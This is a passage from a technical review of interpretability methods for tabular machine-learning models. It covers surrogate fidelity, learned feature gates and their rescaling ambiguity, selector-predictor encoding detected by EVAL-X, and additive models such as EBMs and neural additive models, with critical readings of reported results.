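The gap shrank by more than 95% on every dataset. The networks lost about a sixth of their advantage over the linear model on Adult, a fifth on housing, a third on power and half on MAGIC. Training the network and surrogate side by side, each on its own loss, left the gap at 0.31 on housing, so the improvement came from training the network to reduce it.

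The MAGIC result is puzzling. A mean squared gap of 0.00003 means that the outputs of the network and surrogate typically differ by about 0.005. A linear formula that close to the network should usually make the same decisions and have an F-measure near the network's 0.82, yet the linear model trained directly on the data reached only 0.78. Joint training may have found a better linear formula, which would make the network unnecessary. Or the network's outputs may have moved so close to the decision threshold that tiny differences change the decision. For example, if a loan network gave 0.502 to everyone it approved and 0.498 to everyone it refused, a surrogate that gave everyone 0.5 would have a gap of only 0.000004 but couldn't distinguish the two groups. The task loss discourages such outputs but doesn't rule them out. The surrogate's own F-measure would help show which happened, but Charalampakos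 and colleagues don't report it. Xu and colleagues report plain accuracy for their tree but F-measure and AUC for the network, so readers can't compare the two.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes testing explanations by turning them into a predictor and measuring its accuracy, which could be done with any of these methods. In its experiments with post-hoc explanations, the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and a predictor built from SHAP explanations had 0.895. An additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, had 0.900 when trained directly on the data. The explanations captured most of what the black box had learned about the task, but the additive model did about as well and needs no separate explanation. High accuracy also doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. The paper notes that a predictor built from an unfaithful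 explanation could score well for the wrong reasons.

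## Can a network learn a true ranking of its input features while it trains?

Trees, rules and linear formulas approximate a network's outputs. A ranking of its input features explains less, but it may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the loan model relies more on debt or on income. Mean absolute SHAP values give such a ranking after training. Feature gates, which are learned weights that multiply the inputs, are meant to provide one during training.

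### One score per feature

ScoresActivation, the method of Covaci and colleagues, stores a single score $s_i$ for each of the $d$ features. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one,

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}e^{s_j}},$$

and the first layer of the network works with the weighted features:

$$S(x)=W\,(w\odot x).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $W$ is an ordinary weight matrix. Gradient descent adjusts the scores together with all the other weights. If the loan network finished training with scores of 1.0 for debt, 0.5 for income and −0.5 for years in the job, the gates would be 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and debt would rank first. The gates are the same for every applicant, so the ranking is global.

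Covaci and colleagues placed the gate in front of a transformer block, the attention-based component used in language models, and compared this network with the same one without the gate. Two of their datasets come from standard formulas (Friedman 1 and 2), and another from a generator in the scikit-learn software library. They also made a synthetic dataset with five relevant features and either five or eleven noise features. The medical data cover 569 breast tumours and 151 patients with records of diabetes risk factors. A second version of the diabetes data adds 17 columns of random numbers.

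| Dataset | Accuracy without gate | Accuracy with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman 1 | 85.7% | 95.5% |
| Friedman 2 | 63.4% | 98.2% |
| Scikit-learn generator | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Synthetic, 10 features | 90.6% | 97.3% |
| Synthetic, 16 features | 75.5% | 97.8% |
| Breast cancer | 91.8% | 95.5% |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diabetes with random columns | 92.5% | 94.3% |

These figures are for 1,000 epochs of training. The gated network was more accurate in every comparison, but the ungated network was sometimes a weak baseline. In the synthetic data, the label depends on whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so a logistic regression can represent the rule exactly. With 16 features, the ungated network scored only 75.5%, while always predicting the more common label would score about 68%. On the diabetes data, adding random columns raised the ungated network's accuracy by 4.8 percentage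 points, while adding the gate raised accuracy by 3.2. Differences of that size may therefore be chance, and Covaci and colleagues give only one figure per setting. They also don't explain how they measured accuracy on the Friedman data, where the target is a number rather than a class.

Covaci and colleagues report conflicting timings for both their own ranking and SHAP. They say their ranking takes 2 seconds in one place and a few milliseconds in another, and they call it both 150 times and 150% faster than SHAP.

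### Checking the rankings against the truth

On four of the datasets, Covaci and colleagues compared the gate's ranking with a ranking by mean absolute SHAP value and with the order they took to be true. The numbers below identify features, listed from most to least important.

| Dataset | True order | Gate | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| Friedman 1 | 4, 1, 2, 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
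| Friedman 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 7, 5 | 3, 6, 10, 8 |
| Scikit-learn generator | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 8, 9, 3, 5 | 5, 9, 3, 8, 1 |

The gate and SHAP both ranked the synthetic features perfectly. On the other datasets, the gate put one or two features in the right position and SHAP put at most one. Covaci and colleagues conclude that the gate's rankings are more faithful than SHAP's, but the detailed results support this less than the number of matches does.

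In the synthetic data, the label is 1 when

$$0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.05x_4+0.5x_5>7.5.$$

The five relevant features range from 4 to 10, while the noise features range from 0 to 1. Someone who sorted the columns by their spread, without looking at the labels, would separate the relevant features from the noise. Scale also affects how the scores train. The gradient of the first layer's $k$-th output $y_k$ with respect to score $s_l$ simplifies to

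$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial s_l}=w_l\,(W_{kl}\,x_l-y_k),$$

which contains the feature's own value $x_l$. That value averages 7 for a relevant feature and 0.5 for a noise feature, so scale alone could drive their scores apart. It can't explain the order within the relevant five, however, because they all have the same range. A random order of five features would be right only once in 120 tries, so the gate almost certainly learned this order from the labels. But the task was easy, since the coefficients of a logistic regression would show the same order.

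The diabetes data with random columns would have been a harder test, because those columns range from −100 to 100 and scale would favour them over many of the medical measurements. Covaci and colleagues report accuracy for that dataset but no ranking.

Friedman 1 provides better evidence, because all ten features range from 0 to 1 and only the first five affect the target. The gate's top four features all affect the target, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. SHAP picks the same four. The gate correctly puts feature 4 first but ranks feature 3 above features 1 and 2, which both matter more. SHAP's only clear error is to put feature 1 above feature 4. The gate places two features in the correct position and SHAP places one, although SHAP's order is arguably closer to the truth.

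The Friedman 2 result is hard to interpret. The dataset has four features, but both rankings include higher numbers, so it presumably had extra columns that Covaci and colleagues don't describe. They count it as a success that the gate put feature 1 first. The formula for the target is

$$y=\sqrt{x_0^2+\Bigl(x_1x_2-\frac{1}{x_1x_3}\Bigr)^2}+\text{noise},$$

where feature 1 is $x_0$, which ranges from 0 to 100. The product $x_1x_2$ averages about 470. With the other features at their averages, moving $x_0$ across its whole range changes the target by only about 10, while moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 changes it by hundreds. The "true order" seems to be just the order of the columns, and the gate's one match is a feature that hardly matters.

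The scikit-learn data has the same problem, because its generator determines which features are informative but not their order of importance. On this data, the gate and SHAP picked the same five features but ranked them in nearly opposite orders. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is −0.9. This contradicts the paper's claim of high rank correlation with SHAP.

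Covaci and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the scores of irrelevant features shrink towards zero and that training converges on the right subset. Both arguments assume an extra term in the loss that favours sparse scores, but the training they describe uses only an ordinary prediction loss. They also say that the rankings vary less between training runs than SHAP's, but give no figures.

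### One function, opposite rankings

A more basic problem is that the prediction loss may not determine the ranking at all. Suppose a network multiplies two features by gates of 0.8 and 0.2, and the next layer multiplies the results by weights of 2 and 1. The network's response to each feature depends on the product of its gate and weight:

| | Gates | Next-layer weights | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|
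| First network | 0.8, 0.2 | 2, 1 | 1.6, 0.2 |
| Second network | 0.2, 0.8 | 8, 0.25 | 1.6, 0.2 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. Yet the first ranks feature 1 on top and the second ranks feature 2 on top. In both cases the gates are positive and add up to one, so the softmax doesn't prevent this. In general, if the next layer has weights $W_{ki}$ and the gates change from $g_i$ to any other positive values $g_i'$, the weights

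$$W'_{ki}=W_{ki}\,\frac{g_i}{g'_i}$$

leave the function unchanged. The argument requires a linear layer with unconstrained weights directly after the gate, which is how ScoresActivation defines its first layer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, describe this freedom for factors that scale the internal channels of image networks. They call such factors "not meaningful" as measures of importance when they are next to a free linear layer. The same freedom exists between hidden layers. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that changing only the relative scale of a neuron's weights at the start of training can determine whether several neurons share a feature or one neuron learns it alone, even when the predictions are identical.

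The derivation doesn't prove that training will produce a misleading ranking. If every feature starts with the same gate and similar weights, a feature that reduces the error more will often end up with both a larger gate and larger weights. Let $\gamma$ be a plain gate, without a softmax, and $\omega$ the vector of weights it multiplies. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* proves that $\lVert\omega\rVert^2-\gamma^2$ keeps its starting value throughout training if gradient descent takes very small steps and there is no penalty.

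Suppose two features start with gates of 1 and weights of 0, and their effective weights reach 1.6 and 0.2. The lemma then gives final gates of about 1.48 and 1.02, which rank the features correctly. If the second feature's gate had started at 2 instead, it would have ended at about 2.00, and the weaker feature would rank first. The final gates therefore depend on their starting values, even though the final function is the same.

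On their synthetic data, Covaci and colleagues got the same final ranking whether they started the scores from zero or from the true ranking. Starting from a false ranking would have been more informative, because a gate that starts with the true ranking only has to keep it.

### Making the gates mean something

One remedy is the squared penalty that *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* puts on both the gates and the weights they multiply. For a given effective weight, which is the product of a gate and its weight, the penalty is smallest when the two have equal size. Any initial imbalance between them shrinks exponentially during training, so effective weights of 1.6 and 0.2 end up with gates of about 1.26 and 0.45, whatever the starting values were.

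This ties the gates to the first layer but doesn't control the later ones. If one hidden unit mostly handles income, the network can shrink the weights into that unit and enlarge the weights out of it. Zou and Tian (2026), in *GRIP2*, therefore penalise the deeper layers too. Their loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j\lVert w_j\rVert^a+\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta_{\text{deep}}\rVert^2,$$

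where $w_j$ is the list of first-layer weights attached to feature $j$, $\theta_{\text{deep}}$ stands for all later weights, $\gamma$ now sets the strength of their penalty, and $a$ is between 0 and 1. The size of $w_j$ serves as the feature's importance.

When two features are correlated, such as income and job tenure, the network may be able to use either, and a small change in the penalty can determine which one it keeps. Zou and Tian vary $\lambda$ and $a$ throughout a single training run and average the importances. They also give every feature a *knockoff*, an artificial column that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. A feature's final score is its average importance minus its knockoff's. If the knockoffs are valid, a standard selection rule keeps the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected below a chosen limit.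 This helps a bank decide whether job tenure matters at all, but constructing valid knockoffs requires a good model of how the features vary together.

Noise can also fix the scale of a gate. Pad, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, replace each standardised feature with

$$\tilde x_i=a_i x_i+(1-a_i)z_i,\qquad \sum_i a_i^2=k,$$

where $z_i$ is random noise and $k$ is the number of features the developer wants to keep. They point out that without the noise, the next layer could absorb the gates. With it, a gate of 0.2 passes on $0.2x_i+0.8z_i$. A next-layer weight of 8 restores the signal to $1.6x_i$ but also raises the noise to $6.4z_i$, so a small gate now does real damage. An informative feature gains from a larger gate, and because the squares must add up to $k$, the other gates shrink and their features become noisier. In the end about $k$ gates are close to 1 and the rest are close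 to 0. The developer gets a selection of features and no ranking within it.

*Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) reaches a similar result without fixing the number of features in advance. During training, each gate is

$$z_i=\max\bigl(0,\min(1,\mu_i+\epsilon_i)\bigr),$$

where $\mu_i$ is a learned number and $\epsilon_i$ is fresh noise. The loss includes a penalty on the expected number of gates above zero. A gate at exactly zero removes its feature completely, because no weight in the next layer can bring it back. After training, the noise disappears and the gate becomes $\mu_i$ cut off at 0 and 1. On all the synthetic datasets, including two with five informative features among 500, the gates settled at 0 or 1. When the signal is weak, waiting for them to settle can cause overfitting, so the paper recommends stopping early and using a cutoff such as 0.5. *GRAFT* (2026), a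 method for predicting survival times, uses these gates with one mask for all the patients in a batch, so that the gates reflect the whole population.

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, constrain the next layer directly. They add a linear shortcut from the inputs to the output, so the prediction is $\theta^\top x+g_W(x)$, where $g_W$ is an ordinary network. Training then solves

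$$\min_{\theta,W}\ L(\theta,W)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad |W^{(1)}_{jk}|\le M|\theta_j|\ \text{ for all }j,k,$$

where $W^{(1)}$ holds the network's first-layer weights. With $M=10$ and a shortcut weight of 0.1 for job tenure, no first-layer weight on tenure can exceed 1. If the shortcut weight falls to zero, tenure drops out of the whole model. Setting $M=0$ leaves a linear model with an L1 penalty (the lasso), and a very large $M$ removes the constraint.

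Lemhadri and colleagues start with all the features and gradually raise $\lambda$, so the developer can watch features drop out one at a time. In an experiment on Boston house prices, they added 13 noise features to the 13 real ones. The test error was lowest with 13 features selected, and 12 of those were real. A feature that LassoNet removes has no effect on the output, but the sizes of the remaining shortcut weights don't necessarily measure importance, because later layers can still amplify a feature.

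### A benchmark with equal scales

*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these methods on data where every feature has the same variance, so scale doesn't indicate which features are relevant. In the "ring" data, a point is positive if its first two features place it on a ring. In the XOR data, it is positive if one of the two features is high and the other low. Two harder datasets combine these rules and have four and six relevant features. Each dataset has 1,000 examples, and Passemiers and colleagues added increasing numbers of noise features, up to a total of 2,048.

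The benchmark includes two versions of CancelOut, an older gating layer. *MAFS* (2026) describes the usual form, which multiplies each feature by a sigmoid of its learned score and penalises the gates. The other uses a softmax without a penalty on the gates, which is the same formula as ScoresActivation. The table shows the percentage of the top $p$ features that are truly relevant, where $p$ is the number of relevant features, averaged over all amounts of noise.

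| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR | Ring, XOR and sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| Softmax gate, no penalty | 14 | 22 | 19 | 30 |
| Sigmoid gate with penalty | 21 | 67 | 36 | 59 |
| LassoNet | 35 | 82 | 45 | 64 |
| Saliency maps of an ordinary network | 26 | 54 | 35 | 56 |
| Random forest | 100 | 55 | 89 | 85 |

The softmax gate did about as well as guessing. The penalised sigmoid gate did much better, but the two gates differ in both penalty and activation function, so the benchmark can't separate their effects. The penalised gate clearly beat saliency maps, a post-hoc method based on the network's gradients, only on the XOR data. LassoNet beat both gates on all four datasets.

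The networks' poor predictions partly explain the poor rankings. On the ring data, accuracy approached chance once there were more than 32 features, and no method can recover features that a network hasn't learned to use. Passemiers and colleagues used small networks and few examples, so their results don't rule out that ScoresActivation works better with a transformer and more data, but they show that the formula alone doesn't produce a good ranking.

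### Gates compared with ablation

In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) compared gates with retrain-based ablation, which removes a feature, retrains the network and measures the loss of accuracy. Their network estimates four physiological parameters, such as the strength of the connections between groups of neurons, from simulated EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. A standard model of a small piece of cortex generates the signals from those parameters.

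The network's inputs are seven summary features of the signal at each of five electrodes. In the gated versions, a small extra network computes seven weights from the features, and the main network receives each standardised feature $z_i$ multiplied by its weight $\alpha_i$. One version uses independent sigmoid gates and the other a softmax. Deshmukh and colleagues measured a feature's gate-based importance as the average of $|z_i|\alpha_i$. They repeated everything with nine random seeds, which took 90 training runs and about five hours on a laptop's graphics chip.

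| Feature | Drop in $R^2$ when removed | Rank by ablation | Rank by sigmoid gate | Rank by softmax gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

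$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true parameters that the network's estimates explain. Removing total signal power reduced $R^2$ five times as much as removing any other feature, yet the gates ranked it last or next to last. The average rank correlation between the ablation and gate rankings was −0.61 for the sigmoid version and −0.56 for the softmax version, and it was negative for every seed.

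Poor performance doesn't explain the result, since $R^2$ was 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with sigmoid gates and 0.761 with softmax gates. The two kinds of gate ranked the features fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have been reassured.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Deshmukh and colleagues computed gate-based importance. With the gate weights $\alpha_i$ alone, the correlations were weaker but still negative, at −0.30 and −0.21. The correlations were also negative, at −0.30 and −0.33, after they excluded both total power and dominant frequency, so neither feature caused the whole effect.

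The benchmark measures how well a retrained network does without a feature, which is slightly different from how much the finished network uses that feature. Hjorth mobility, dominant frequency and spectral slope all describe how fast the signal oscillates. A network could rely heavily on the first two, yet a retrained network could manage without either one by using the others. Ablation would then rank them low because they are replaceable, while the gates might rank them high because the network uses them. This could explain why the gates rank those two features highest, but not why they rank total power near the bottom when removing it harms the network most. Deshmukh and colleagues leave open what the gates were measuring.

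Their gates also depend on the input, whereas ScoresActivation has one fixed score per feature, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. The extra network receives all seven features and sets all seven gates, so total power could affect the output by changing the other six gates, even if its own gate stayed low. A fixed gate can't do this, but the rescaling problem fully applies to it.

Input-dependent gates are common because different cases may call for different features. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) makes the chance of selecting each feature depend on separate context variables. TabNet, a network for tabular data, learns masks that vary by input. Deshmukh and colleagues note that its masks identified the relevant features on synthetic data. But on the Adult census data, learned masks and attention scores agreed little with Kernel SHAP.

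### Selections that reveal the answer

An input-dependent mask can be misleading in a way that leaves accuracy untouched. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together. A *selector* looks at the whole input and chooses a few features, and a *predictor* sees only those features and gives the answer. The two best-known examples are L2X, which selects a fixed number of features, and INVASE, which penalises the number selected. Both can be described with the objective

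$$\max\ \mathbb E\bigl[\log q_{\text{pred}}\bigl(y\mid m(x,s)\bigr)-\lambda R(s)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the selection, $m(x,s)$ is the input with everything else hidden, and $R(s)$ grows with the number of features shown.

Since the selector receives every feature, it can predict the answer itself and pass it on through its choice of features. A loan selector could show only income for applicants it predicts will repay and only debt for those it predicts will default. The predictor could then get the answer from which field is filled in, without using the number in it. A rejected applicant would be told that the reason was debt, even if her debt had no effect on the prediction.

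Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under the objective is for the selector to pass at most one feature per input to the predictor. In their experiment with handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while passing the predictor a single pixel out of 784.

EVAL-X is designed to detect such codes. It trains a separate predictor on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. This predictor is trained without the selector, so it can't have learned the code. Retraining a predictor on the selector's own masks wouldn't reveal the code, because the new predictor would learn it too.

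| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, the 11.4% for L2X is close to guessing. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. It trains its predictor on random selections of features, so only the selector adapts to the predictor and the two can't jointly learn a code. The fairest comparison is with BASE-X, which is almost the same except that it trains the two networks jointly.

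Joint training can also hide features that determine which other features matter. Suppose a bank's network scores new employees by their debt and everyone else by their income. The selector can show debt for the first group and income for the second, and the predictor can use this choice to determine which rule to apply. Job tenure then never appears in an explanation, although it affects every decision. Jethani and colleagues tested this with three synthetic datasets in which the sign of an eleventh feature determines which of two formulas produces the label. REAL-X selected that feature every time, INVASE in 38–47% of cases and L2X in 24–62%. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the first dataset, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections and 1.3% of INVASE's.

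REAL-X has a built-in advantage under EVAL-X because both train their predictors on random masks. A chest X-ray study provides more independent evidence. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 images by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method, BASE-X, had 2.29.

These selections are local. *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (2022) notes that adding up scores from individual inputs can produce a global selection, but this requires running the selector on every input in the sample. A single fixed set of gates avoids that work. It also avoids the encoding problem, because gates that are the same for every input can't carry information about a particular input.

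Random masks don't prevent every kind of encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that encode a chosen prediction and still pass EVAL-X. One method selects the words in a text that occur most often with the chosen label. On a dataset of film reviews, selecting ten words this way gave an accuracy of 83.7% under EVAL-X, high enough that the test did not flag encoding. A word such as "dull" is real evidence of a negative review, so even a predictor trained without the selector will respond to it. The selector in REAL-X could presumably do the same by working out the class from the whole review and then showing only the words that support it.

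## Why not train a model that is its own explanation?

Most of the methods described so far leave a bank with a network that makes the decisions and a separate description that only partly matches the network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that for high-stakes decisions, a developer should drop the network and train a model that people can read directly.

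She first argues that an explanation is wrong about the black box on any input where the two disagree. If they agree on every input, the explanation computes the same function, so the bank could use it instead of the black box. For example, if a small tree agrees with the loan network on 90% of 10,000 applicants, the network handles the other 1,000 by some rule the tree doesn't show.

The same figures limit how much more accurate the network can be than the tree. Both models output yes or no, so exactly one of them is right on each of the 1,000 disagreements. If the network is right on 600 and the tree on 400, using the network adds 200 correct decisions, or 2 percentage points of accuracy, but leaves 1,000 decisions unexplained.

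An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only inputs that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

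The dilemma also applies to penalised training, since tree-regularized networks still disagree with their trees on some inputs. But it doesn't follow that a readable model will be accurate enough, and on speech data a standalone tree did worse than a tree-regularized network. Rudin therefore adds the empirical claim that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Long forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

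### A sum of curves

For tables, the main readable alternative is an *additive model*, which adds up a separate function of each feature:

$$g\bigl(\mathbb E[y]\bigr)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline and $g$ is a link function. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A developer can plot each $f_j$ as a curve, with the feature's value on the x-axis and its contribution on the y-axis.

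Take the applicant who earns 28,000, owes 45% of her income and has held her job for nine years. With made-up curves, the bank's calculation might be:

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.41 |
| Income of 28,000 | −0.50 |
| Debt of 45% | −1.10 |
| Nine years in job | +0.35 |
| Total | −0.84 |

Log-odds of −0.84 correspond to a probability of 0.30. Every applicant with debt of 45% loses the same 1.10 in log-odds, whatever their income, so three plots describe the whole lending policy. The plots are both the global explanation and the prediction rule, so the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model.

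A developer could add 1 to the income curve and subtract 1 from the debt curve without changing any prediction. To prevent this, the usual methods shift each curve so that its contributions average zero over the training data.

### Boosted trees and small networks

Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, provide software for the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which builds its curves from many tiny decision trees:

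1. Fit a shallow tree to the model's current errors, using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of its output to the predictions.
2. Do the same with the second feature, then the third, and so on.
3. Return to the first feature and repeat for thousands of rounds.
4. Add up all the trees for each feature. The result is a curve made of steps, which the program stores as a lookup table.

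As *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains, each tree in ordinary boosting can use any of the features, whereas each tree in an EBM uses only one, so the model stays additive. EBMs also repeat the fitting on random subsets of the data. According to *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023), this makes each feature's curve smoother and gives it a confidence interval.

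A *neural additive model* replaces the trees with one small network per feature. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, add the networks' outputs and train them all together by gradient descent. Ordinary units tended to smooth over sharp jumps in the data, so they also tried units of the form

$$h(x)=f\bigl(e^{w}(x-b)\bigr).$$

A weight of $w=4$ multiplies the input by about 55, so the curve can rise steeply without very large weights.

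On credit data from FICO, a credit-scoring company, the neural additive model predicted scores with an error of 3.49, compared with 3.51 for an EBM, 3.35 for XGBoost (a standard boosted-tree black box) and 3.32 for an ordinary neural network. Linear regression had an error of 4.34, so the neural additive model achieved about 84% of the ordinary network's improvement over linear regression.

### Interactions between features

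An additive model fails when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a city's bicycle rentals may be high at 8 am on working days but low at that hour on days off, and a single curve for the hour has to average the two. In the extreme case, where the target is the product of two independent features centred on zero, each feature has no effect on average, so both curves are flat and the model learns nothing.

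The usual remedy is to add functions of two features, $f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$, which a developer can plot as heat maps. EBM software ranks the possible pairs and adds the most promising ones. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared EBMs with and without pairs against two black boxes, using mostly default settings.

| Data and measure | Linear model | EBM, curves only | EBM, curves and pairs | XGBoost | Neural network |
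|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 | 0.512 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 | 56.1 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.670 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.824 |

Interactions and the choice of model hardly affect error on the diabetes data. On the bicycle rental data, adding pairwise interactions halves the EBM's error, but XGBoost's error is still clearly lower.

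Some of what remains involves three or more features at once, and *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) measures how much. Its model, MJBoost, adds up units of the form $g\bigl(\sum_p\phi_p(x_p)\bigr)$. Each unit sums one curve per feature and passes the total through an outer curve. Because the outer curve is nonlinear, any number of features can interact, yet the fitted model still splits exactly into single-feature effects, pair effects and a remainder.

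On 35 regression tasks, single and pair effects reproduced a median of 99.2% of the variance in MJBoost's predictions. Dropping the remainder raised the test error by a median of 4.1%, but on four tasks the error grew by 252% to 1,981%. Dropping a small remainder can raise the error this much when the full model is very accurate. For example, if a model's error is 1% of the target's standard deviation, removing a part with 0.8% of the variance adds an error of about 9% of that standard deviation.

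MJBoost had a significantly lower error than an EBM on 21 of the tasks and a higher error on 2. Against LightGBM, a boosted-tree black box that Cheon and colleagues tuned for each task, it won on 10, tied on 13 and lost on 12. However, people can't read MJBoost's remainder, so the model is partly a black box where the remainder matters most.

### Curves that change with a condition

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) avoids heat maps by giving a feature several curves and a simple rule for choosing among them:

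$$g\bigl(\mathbb E[y]\bigr)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i^{(r_i(x_{-i}))}(x_i),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for all the other features and $r_i$ picks the curve. In the bicycle model, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am the first adds 246 rentals and the second subtracts 122. A bank's model could likewise have one debt curve for low earners and another for everyone else.

The developer first trains a black box, XGBoost by default, to find the interactions. For each feature whose effect varies a lot in that model, the developer then fits a small tree to find conditions under which the effect is nearly constant. A selection step keeps only the trees that contribute enough to an additive imitation of the black box. Finally, a boosting program fits the curves to the real outcomes. The finished model doesn't need the black box, but it can't contain an interaction that the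 black box missed.

On 24 datasets, these models added about eight curves each to an ordinary additive model and never did worse than the additive model alone. They matched or beat XGBoost on 6 of 10 classification datasets but only 3 of 14 regression datasets. Where XGBoost beat the ordinary additive model, the extra curves closed a median of 31% of the gap in classification and 37% in regression. EBMs with pairwise interactions were still more accurate than these models on 8 of the regression datasets and 3 of the classification datasets.

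The plots are slightly harder to read than they look. The bicycle model uses different temperature curves before and after 6:30 am, so moving from 6 am to 7 am adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the curve for the hour doesn't show. A dotted line on the plot marks this jump.

### A linear model with a local correction

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, start from TabICLv2, a *tabular foundation model*. This is a large pretrained network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts new rows without further training. Their method, TICL³, uses it to construct a linear formula for each row:

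$$s(x)=\bigl(b+w^\top x\bigr)+\bigl(b_x+w_x^\top x\bigr).$$

The first bracket is a single linear model for the whole table, fitted to the foundation model's predictions. For the second, TICL³ finds the 400 training rows that the foundation model represents most similarly to $x$, and fits another linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. If the first model subtracts 0.010 from the repayment score for each point of debt and the second adds back 0.004, each point lowers this applicant's score by 0.006.

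Eisenberg and colleagues tested classification accuracy on four collections of datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows in each dataset.

| Collection | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | EBM | CatBoost (boosted trees) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 datasets) | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 73.8% |
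| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 78.0% |

TICL³ comes closer to the best black box than the EBM does, but it gives up much of what makes an additive model attractive. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was right 76.1% of the time and the full method 89.9%. The two therefore disagree on at least 13.8% of cases, so an auditor who read only the shared formula would have a poor global explanation. The added accuracy comes from local corrections, and each prediction requires running the foundation model and fitting a new one.

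The local formula doesn't fully explain a prediction either, because it doesn't show how the foundation model chose the 400 rows. Even if income has a coefficient of zero, it could determine which past applicants TICL³ compares someone with, and so change her score. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Exact curves that mislead

Readers can draw the wrong conclusions even from a perfectly faithful explanation. Suppose that, in the bank's records, every extra year in the job goes with 2,000 more in income. A model that adds 0.10 to the log-odds per year of tenure and ignores income makes the same predictions for past applicants as one that adds 0.05 per 1,000 of income and ignores tenure. Each model's curves describe it exactly, but an auditor can't tell from the records which feature affects repayment. An EBM, which is trained on one feature at a time in rotation, would tend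 to split the effect between them, so the auditor would see two gentle slopes instead of one steep one.

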